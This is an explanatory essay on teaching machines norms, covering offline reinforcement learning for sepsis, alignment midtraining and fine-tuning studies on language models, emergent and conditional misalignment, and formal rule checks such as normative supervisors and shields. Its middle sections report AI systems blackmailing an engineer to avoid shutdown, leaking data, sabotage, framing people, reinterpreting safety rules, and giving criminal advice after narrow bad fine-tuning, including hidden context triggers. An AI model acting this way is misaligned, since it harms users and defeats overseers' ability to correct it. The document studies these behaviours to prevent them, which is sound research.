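Later policies varied in how closely they followed medical practice. One in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) classified 69.9% of doctors' recorded actions as suboptimal. If those disagreements were spread evenly, fewer than 1% of records with just four decisions would contain none. The policy in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommended about as much fluid as doctors gave, and its designers again compared mortality with the difference between recommended and actual doses. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which based a tool for clinicians on the AI Clinician, cited an estimate that such models could cut mortality from about 13% to about 5%, which remains a hypothesis without a trial.

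Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on the same patients with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Ten of the 13 earlier studies they list had used only four-hour steps. Shorter steps let a system react sooner, but an 80-hour record contains 80 decisions to match with one-hour steps, compared with 20 with four-hour steps. To stop most weights from falling to zero, they tested a softened version of each policy that followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and imitated the doctors otherwise. They also capped the largest weights.

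The one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall when training used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed with a different training method. This is a reason to question the four-hour convention. However, Sun and Tang used the same database as the AI Clinician's designers and, like them, estimated the results from past treatment, so their study can't show that any of these policies would save lives.

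### Learning without live mistakes

A system can make mistakes on a simulated patient without harming a real one, and doctors could label the situations it reaches, much as in DAgger. However, a simulator built from hospital records is least reliable where the records are sparse, including in situations that follow a departure from normal treatment. A system can also ask for help with unfamiliar cases, if it can recognise them.

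Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do and look for the best of their decisions. They also suggest offering several options for a doctor to choose from, which leaves more records with a weight above zero. This makes evaluation possible but limits how far a policy can depart from current practice. For half of all 20-step records to match a policy throughout, the policy would have to agree with the doctors about 97% of the time at each step, so it could change only about one decision in 30.

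## What language models learn from examples of conduct

A sepsis policy starts from hospital records and a goal that its designers chose. A language model starts with much more, because it has already learned to predict text in pretraining. To do this well, it has to capture how doctors, judges and villains tend to behave. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conduct could not teach all this from scratch, but it can change which of these patterns the model follows.

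### Two values from one set of cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a deliberately trivial example. The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that had only been pretrained, and trained each on artificial documents about a different specification, a written statement of how a model should behave and why. Training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning is called midtraining. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

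The first copy later preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions in politics. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly.

A hospital's cases can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on ten cases in which doctors honoured a Jehovah's Witness's competent refusal of blood. The cases fit the norm "honour competent refusals" ($h_1$) and also the norm "defer to religious belief" ($h_2$). If $E$ stands for the ten cases, the odds between the two norms are

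$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid E)}{P(h_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid h_1)}{P(E \mid h_2)}$$

Both norms predict the ten decisions equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where pretraining left them. Adding a hundred more such cases would not change the odds. Documents that explain why a competent refusal binds doctors would change the first factor, and an honoured refusal by a patient with no religion would change the second. Training doesn't explicitly calculate these odds, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how pretraining fills the gap that made the intensive-care clinician's values impossible to infer from her choices. Pretraining may fill that gap with assumptions that the hospital would not choose.

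The cheese result has held up only partly in replication. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment as closely as possible on six models. For each model and value, it measured how much more the documents changed the model with the cheese transcripts than without them. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and Nemo showed the reverse. In three models, the pro-American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese transcripts. Documents can evidently shift a model's values directly, but whether they also change what it learns from later examples seems to depend on the model and the value.

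### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, an AI system could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models.

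Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model had to read emails and act by itself. They think it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also cites evidence that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

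To show the model good conduct in similar dilemmas, the researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts and used another model to discard any in which the assistant took the harmful option. Training Sonnet 4 on the rest reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still declined the harmful option but more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

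The most efficient examples looked nothing like the tests. In these, a *user* faced a dilemma, such as whether to get round a safety procedure for a good cause, and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas:

| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
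| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
| More of these, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a process to see how much that step contributed. To produce the advice, a Claude model wrote a prompt, revised it, drafted a response and then rewrote the response with the relevant part of Anthropic's specification document in view. Without the prompt revision, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the response rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as with no advice.

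The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like dilemmas. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

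Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from the conduct alone. This is plausible, because reasons rule out some of the norms that would fit the decision by itself. In the hospital's ten cases, "accept the refusal" fits both norms, but adding "because she understands the consequences and nobody has pressured her" leaves only one that fits. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions also called for honesty, openness and deference to people, and the rewriting could have improved anything in a response that fell short of the specification. A cleaner test would be to delete only the reasons from the best responses and train a second model on what was left.

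### Documents, stories and specifications

A model can also learn reasons for good conduct before it sees any demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's specification, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' motives as well as their actions, and were not about blackmail. Misconduct in the blackmail test fell from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with the 22% average because the test used a different starting point.

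The model recalled the specification less accurately when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. They suggest that models acquire facts mainly from document-like text in pretraining, and learn from chat how to use them. The model did not fully apply what it had learned to itself, since it gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and about what "you" believe.

Li and colleagues used similar dilemmas to test midtraining. In these, a company's email agent learns it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. Their specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After midtraining, they fine-tuned two Qwen models on simple conversations that followed the specification.

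They compared this with deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. The comparison used only the fine-tuning stage of that method, with the reasoning written out in the examples and no midtraining. Baines and colleagues later measured the same trained models again:

| Misconduct | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, measured again | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, measured again |
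|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The figures are robust, although the advantage over the baseline shrinks to three or four percentage points on Qwen3. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and got similar results, but they reused the original midtrained models, so they did not test whether new documents would have the same effect.

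Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On Qwen2.5, Li and colleagues matched the baseline's performance with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents used in midtraining. On Qwen3, the baseline caught up when it had enough examples with written-out reasoning, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. A harder test might again show a difference between them, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining may add little when a developer can do a great deal of training in reasoning.

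### Rules and explained rules

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison of norms with and without reasons. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower rules until it was as long as the second. The models trained on each specification received equal amounts of text and demonstrations.

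Both longer specifications reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5 this occurred in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A hospital that wants a model to follow its consent policy could therefore gain from explaining the policy and from spelling it out in more detail. But all these tests used fictional office dilemmas, mostly about an AI system's own survival, and none asked a model to advise on a patient. The models are also older than those in use today. The two studies are not independent, because Li and colleagues are Anthropic staff and fellows, and three of the five also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

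### When a few examples contradict the document

Real records contain mistakes, so it matters how well midtraining stands up to examples that conflict with it. Baines and colleagues, who work outside Anthropic, built an artificial world to test this. In it, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that sets out which crews qualify and gives priority to those that have had the least work. The researchers trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same result.

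When following the charter later conflicted with saving money, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to save money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time before the change and 46% after it.

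The odds formula makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, so they don't count for either. If each of the 164 were only 10% more probable under the motive of saving money, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by

$$1.1^{164} \approx 6{,}000{,}000$$

A hospital can't assume that many good examples will outweigh a few bad ones. If the good ones are all easy cases, the few examples where different norms lead to different actions may determine what the model learns. In the invented hospital's records of severe bleeding, half of those examples were wrong.

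The change was also hard to detect in conversation. The model that broke the charter could still recite it, and endorsed it about as readily as the model that followed it.

Results were better in the email dilemmas, where the contrary examples were not competing with ambiguous ones. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that violated the specification, midtrained Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. With 20% replaced, the rate returned to its level before any training. Qwen3 reached that level only with 80% replaced.

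Describing a norm without demonstrating it worked less well. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. Midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. Most of these results each come from a single training run, in a world much simpler than a hospital. They suggest that a hospital should demonstrate any norm it cares about rather than rely on a model to apply a guideline just because the text was in its training data.

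Evidence also conflicts on how long the effect of documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that it mostly faded. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. After training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two models behaved similarly in realistic tests. Differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results. Anthropic's documents discussed a specification, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone.

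### Bad medical advice and misconduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also bring out unwanted patterns. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. In some of their models, about 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent.

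Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied health more systematically in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions about health and three answers to each: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They did the same for seven other subjects, including law and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 test questions.

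Training on correct answers did no harm, but training on wrong answers in each subject tested produced broad misconduct, slightly more when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The result for subtle errors is more worrying for medicine, because a reviewer could easily miss them.

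Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A model that takes on such a character becomes more likely to give the bad medical advice in its training examples, but it also acquires the character's other habits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a related account by Soligo and colleagues, in which "be bad in general" is easier for a model to learn than "be bad only about medicine".

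How common the effect appears depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned merely because it gives more bad medical advice. Nearly a quarter of Wang and colleagues' test questions were about health, so some of their health models' misconduct may have been of this kind, though the bank robbery cannot have been. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 sets of training data on 3,202 questions, excluding any question from the same field as the training. Control models, fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no misconduct. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misconduct can misbehave in very different ways, so a single rate is a poor guide to what a particular model will do.

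### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misconduct outside the training task appeared when 25% of the advice was wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. These thresholds don't hold in every experiment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two smaller models showed negligible emergent misalignment after training on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat.

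A hospital archive with 1% of its labels wrong has an error rate well below these levels. Its errors would also differ from those in these experiments, where researchers had a model write wrong answers on purpose. An honest mistake in a patient's record may not suggest a malicious author, and none of these experiments used real clinical errors as training data.

A low score for misconduct on the usual tests is not conclusive, though. When 5% of the training data was bad health advice, Wang and colleagues found no misconduct, but the feature for dubious characters was already more active. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on such small shares of bad data can misbehave, but only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned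 answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when they asked it to answer in a template that resembled code, and still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Some misconduct appeared in this format even with 5% insecure code.

Another of their experiments is closer to a hospital's situation because all the bad examples concerned one subject. They trained models on recipes that contained poison only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. If a hospital's worst labels all concerned refusals of treatment, a model might conceivably behave well until somebody refused treatment. Nobody has tested this with medical data, and the poisoned recipes were deliberately lethal.

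The stated purpose of an example also affects what a model learns. When Betley and colleagues added to each request a statement that the user wanted the insecure code for teaching, the model learned to write the same code without becoming misaligned on the usual tests. This is evidence from outside Anthropic that reasons matter. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a later model, still misbehaved when a test question mentioned an educational purpose.

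### Undoing the damage

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse, at least in a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model they had trained on such code on about 120 examples of secure code, and misconduct fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice, which had nothing to do with the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%. They did not report the same repair for a model trained on bad medical advice.

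Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the coding tasks. The repair may therefore have taught them to behave well only in some contexts, leaving the old behaviour in place in others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a comparison of several methods for preventing the effect during training, none of which let a model learn the narrow fault without wider misconduct. For a hospital, it would be safer to correct the labels and retrain from the original model than to train the faulty model further on good examples.

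### Good conduct in health that carries over

If training a model on bad medical advice can cause misconduct in other fields, training it on good medical conduct might improve its behaviour elsewhere too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and is rewarded for the better ones. They compared two models with the same training for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one continued with standard material, while the other practised on health conversations and was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution about risk. In one conversation, the model had to withdraw a claim about turmeric and Crohn's disease because it could not verify the study behind it.

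The model trained on these conversations did better on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks. When the researchers drew the conversations from many fields, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Health scores also rose when the training included no health or science conversations.

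This is evidence from a second developer that a narrow set of well-chosen examples can improve conduct broadly. It doesn't show that the reasons caused the improvement, because the researchers did not compare training with and without them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. One had already practised good conduct through reinforcement learning, while the other had been through no reinforcement learning. The first lost somewhat less of its performance on health, and far less on tests in other fields. The researchers acknowledge that this protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the examples of good conduct.

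## Checking a learned policy against written rules

Training on examples, documents or reasons changes what a system tends to do, but it doesn't guarantee how the system will treat the next patient. If a hospital can also write a norm as a rule, it can check the learned policy against that rule in three ways. People can read what the system learned, a program can prove properties of its choices before deployment, or a runtime check can compare each proposed action with the rules before the system acts.

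### Reading what the system learned

GenEth's first driving rule was easy to repair because anyone could read its clauses. Readable rules can also show what a program has failed to learn. Dyoub and colleagues wanted their customer-service chatbot to learn that it is unethical to mislead customers or to manipulate them through fear or anger. After four training cases, the program had learned that an answer is unethical if no evidence supports it or if it spreads a false belief, but its rules didn't mention fear or anger.

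Neither condition in the learned rule involves emotions. The trainer marked the third answer, which exploited the customer's emotions and spread a false belief, as unethical, but accepted the fourth, which exploited emotions without spreading a false belief. The rule therefore lets the chatbot frighten a customer into buying something, as long as what it says is true and supported by evidence. Someone who knows the intended norm can spot this at once and look for the cause. The fourth label may be wrong, or "exploits emotions" may be too broad, since it covers both manipulation and harmless appeals to feelings.

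A computer can also search such rules for contradictions. Dyoub and colleagues write theirs in answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy every rule at once. As they explain in their 2020 paper, a programmer can add constraints that rule out particular combinations of conclusions, and some programs then have no solution. Suppose a hospital requires its chatbot to answer every question about side effects, and adds the constraint that no answer may be both required and unethical. A question about a side effect that nobody has studied would leave the program without a solution, which reveals a conflict between the written rule and the learned one. Dyoub and colleagues do not report such a check, but they propose that ethicists approve the rules a program generates. Ethicists would still need to approve the rules after a contradiction check, because the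 chatbot's two conditions are consistent and still permit manipulation.

Learned weights are harder to interpret than the clauses of a written rule. In the invented map used earlier to explain METHAD, a weight of −2 on a competent refusal looks like respect for autonomy, but the output still favoured treatment. METHAD's own weights combine over several steps, so an ethicist could find each one reasonable and still be surprised by the recommendation.

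### Proving how an agent will choose

A model checker takes a formal model of a system and determines whether a stated property holds in every course of events the model allows. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied this technique to agents that choose between plans on ethical grounds.

One example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its designers ranked four harms from most to least serious: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A planner proposes landing sites, and the agent prefers the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles. The possible sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. One or more might be available, which gives 15 combinations. A model checker confirmed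 that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field, and that its other choices also followed the ranking.

The agent provably picks the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the plans reach the agent already labelled with the principles they affect. If the planner overlooks some walkers and labels their field as empty, the aircraft may land on them even though the proof is correct. The proof also does not cover plans that the planner failed to propose.

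The arrangement is still useful for learned systems. A learned component could propose treatments, and a small agent with explicit rules could choose among them. A model checker can verify the small agent without verifying the learned component, which may be far too complicated to check.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

An agent can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes another experiment, in which researchers gave a robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and proved that it would break the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. The proof showed that they had programmed the laws correctly, but it did not assess whether the laws were good.

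While helping to build an ethical reasoner for a smart home, Dennis and Fisher discovered how easily a sensible-looking rule can fail. The reasoner applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity.

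Then they considered a fire at night, when the occupants need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was a bad consequence that served as the means to a good one, so the reasoner ruled out evacuating the house. The overall benefit of +9 made no difference, because the principle requires each condition to be met separately.

The designers wanted to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. This kind of check takes a situation where everybody knows the right answer and tests whether the rules produce it. Dennis and Fisher argue that it is necessary even when the people affected have read and approved the rules, since many of them would have missed this consequence. The designers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so it no longer counts as part of the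 means of escape.

More recent work checks both whether a decision model meets its specification and whether it is the right model. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for example, does this using Petri nets, a mathematical notation for conditions and the events they make possible.

### A reminder robot meets a refusal

Suppose a robot brings a patient her tablets and she refuses one. Its learned policy rates four actions: leaving, asking again, telling the nurse, and hiding the tablet in her food. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes a runtime check called a normative supervisor that could compare these actions with a set of norms. The norms here are invented:

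- Hiding a tablet in food counts as treating the patient.
- Telling the nurse counts as disclosing the refusal.
- The robot must not treat a patient who has refused.
- The robot must not disclose a refusal.
- The robot may disclose a refusal if the missed dose would do harm.
- The robot must tell the nurse if the missed dose could kill. This duty outranks the ban on disclosure.

The supervisor works through four steps:

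1. It describes the situation in the terms that the norms use, such as "the patient has refused" and "the missed dose would do harm".
2. It passes these facts and the norms to a theorem prover, which derives the duties in force.
3. It removes the forbidden actions and lets the learned policy choose its favourite from the rest.
4. If every action breaks some norm, it allows only those that break the least.

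| Situation | Duties in force | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet is a vitamin | Do not treat, do not disclose | Leave or ask again |
| A missed dose would do some harm | Do not treat | Leave, ask again or tell the nurse |
| A missed dose could kill | Do not treat, tell the nurse | Tell the nurse |
| A missed dose could kill, but the robot's radio is broken | Do not treat, tell the nurse | Leave or ask again, as the least serious violations |

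In the last row, every action the robot can still take breaks the duty to tell the nurse. Hiding the tablet also breaks the ban on treatment, so a supervisor that counts broken norms would exclude that action.

### Exceptions, conflicts and second-best duties

The first two norms define terms. They save the designers from listing every way to treat somebody, because a new norm can state that dissolving a tablet in tea counts as treatment too. The ban on disclosure and its exception need rules of different strengths, which Neufeld writes in a formal language called defeasible deontic logic:

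$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hide} &\rightarrow \text{treat}\\
\text{refused} &\Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{disclose}\\
\text{harm} &\leadsto_O \text{disclose}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds without exception. The second creates a duty not to disclose, which holds unless something defeats it. The third stops the second from applying when a missed dose would do harm, but it can't create a duty to disclose, so the robot is then free to tell the nurse or not.

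A plain list of prohibitions handles exceptions badly. The rule "Never disclose a refusal" would keep the robot silent even if the patient might die. A programmer could add "unless the missed dose would do harm", but would have to add it to every prohibition it affects and revise them all whenever the exception changed.

When two duties conflict, the supervisor follows their ranking and treats the result as fully compliant. That seems right when the agent did nothing to cause the conflict, as in Neufeld's example of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. But if the robot had promised the patient that it would tell nobody, it would have caused the conflict itself. The supervisor imposes no penalty for breaking the promise, though one might teach the robot not to make such promises.

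Duties that arise only after another duty has been broken are the hardest to handle. Suppose the hospital adds that if the robot doesn't tell the nurse, it must leave her a note. If the rule is written as "never fail to tell the nurse", then once the robot has failed to tell her, it has broken the rule whether or not it leaves a note. If the rule is written as "tell the nurse or leave a note", leaving a note becomes just as good as telling her.

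Neufeld's logic can state the second-best duty, which is to leave a note, but the supervisor doesn't apply it properly. The robot can take only one action at a time, so the duty to tell the nurse strictly rules out leaving a note and overrides the weaker rule that requires one. A robot that learns from penalties therefore gets the same penalty for leaving a note as for doing nothing. Neufeld suggests penalties that grow with the number of norms an action breaks, but has not shown that an agent can learn second-best duties from them.

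### Shields that plan ahead

The supervisor considers only the current action, but some violations can be prevented only if they are caught more than one action ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem with a shield, which computes in advance which actions could lead to a violation later.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses a water tank that must stay below 100 litres to illustrate a shield, which blocks actions that could break a written rule. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. It may let in two litres a second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore stops a controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93, the level can reach 99 before the valve can close, but from 94 it can reach 100. Similarly, if a drug keeps lowering blood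 pressure for hours after a dose, a shield would have to stop the doses before blood pressure reaches its lower limit.

To build the shield, a program models the situation as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever happens next. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation while interfering as little as possible.

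The proof assumes that the real environment behaves only in ways the model allows. Engineers know how much water a valve lets in, but there is no comparable limit on how quickly a patient with sepsis can deteriorate. If the model allows for every conceivable deterioration, the shield may block nearly all doses, but if it allows for less, the guarantee doesn't cover patients who deteriorate faster than that, and they need it most.

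### What a check costs

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated robots, a simulated car, the water tank and an Atari submarine game. The shielded learners performed at least as well as the others and often learned faster. Neufeld's results were less favourable. They come from a small version of the game Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost earns 200 points but the norms forbid it. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

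| Training | Supervisor during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With penalties for violations | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| With penalties for violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to a trained policy eliminated violations but ruined the agent's play, because the policy relied on eating ghosts and had not learned what to do instead. Penalties during training removed about five sixths of the violations, and combining them with the supervisor gave the best result on everything except a single ghost. Alshiekh and colleagues' learners probably avoided this loss of performance because they trained with the shield and could adapt to it.

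A treatment policy might behave in the same way. If it learned to schedule major operations on the assumption that blood would be available, a check that blocks the transfusion halfway through surgery comes too late. A policy trained with the rule could learn to treat the patient's anaemia before the operation.

The penalties need little tuning. If $V_p(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty for a policy $\pi$ when each violation costs $p$, then for any other cost $q$

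$$V_p(\pi) = \frac{p}{q}\,V_q(\pi)$$

Changing the penalty for a violation multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same factor, so the policy with the fewest expected violations stays the same. One of Neufeld's two training methods first narrows the choice to the actions with the best expected compliance, then picks the one with the highest expected score. The other adds expected compliance and expected score together, so compliance needs a large enough weight. Both methods arrived at the same policy. When Neufeld added a norm that permits eating ghosts, both produced agents that ate as many ghosts as the ordinary agent, so the exception worked as intended.

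### Testing the plan instead of the action

All these checks need somebody to supply the rules. The ambulance example earlier used one of three formal tests that Kim and colleagues propose in their 2019 paper as a source of them. They apply the tests to an action plan, which consists of an action and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. If agent $a$ has reasons $C(a)$ for action $A(a)$, the plan passes the generalisation test if

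$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everybody could adopt the plan while the agent's reasons for it still applied. Suppose the reminder robot plans to lie about a tablet whenever a lie would persuade a reluctant patient. If every such robot did this, patients would stop believing them, so the lies would no longer persuade anyone. The plan fails if patients really would react this way, which a survey could test.

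The autonomy test asks whether the plan is compatible with other people's ethical plans. If $C_1$ and $A_1$ are the agent's reasons and action, and $C_2$ and $A_2$ are the other person's, the agent's plan passes if

$$\Diamond_a \neg P(C_1 \wedge C_2)\ \vee\ \Diamond_a P(A_1 \wedge A_2)$$

The agent must be able to believe rationally either that the two sets of reasons can't both apply or that the two actions can both happen. Kim and colleagues imagine a woman who steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing an oncoming car. Pulling her back doesn't violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming.

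The result depends on knowing the other person's plan. Suppose a patient refuses a tablet because she is allergic to penicillin and wrongly thinks it contains some. Hiding the tablet in her food is compatible with a plan to refuse penicillin, but it violates her autonomy if her plan is to refuse any tablet she doesn't trust. A robot that guesses the first plan would have a formal justification for deceiving her, although it could have told her what was in the tablet.

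The utility test requires the agent to consider only plans that pass the other two tests and choose the one it can rationally believe will do the most good overall. A forced transfusion violates autonomy, so the agent can't choose it, however many years of life it might add. The autonomy test depends only on what is possible. A driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian passes it even if the car behind will probably hit his, because it might not. The risk to the person behind counts only in the utility test.

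### When a term in the rule is wrong

Suppose a rule forbids treating any competent patient who refuses, and a learned classifier decides who is competent. It wrongly marks 10% of competent refusers as lacking capacity. The policy behind it proposes treatment for everybody, so the rule has to catch every refusal. For 100 competent patients who refuse, the result is:

| | Marked as competent | Marked as lacking capacity |
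|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| What the check does | Blocks treatment | Allows treatment |
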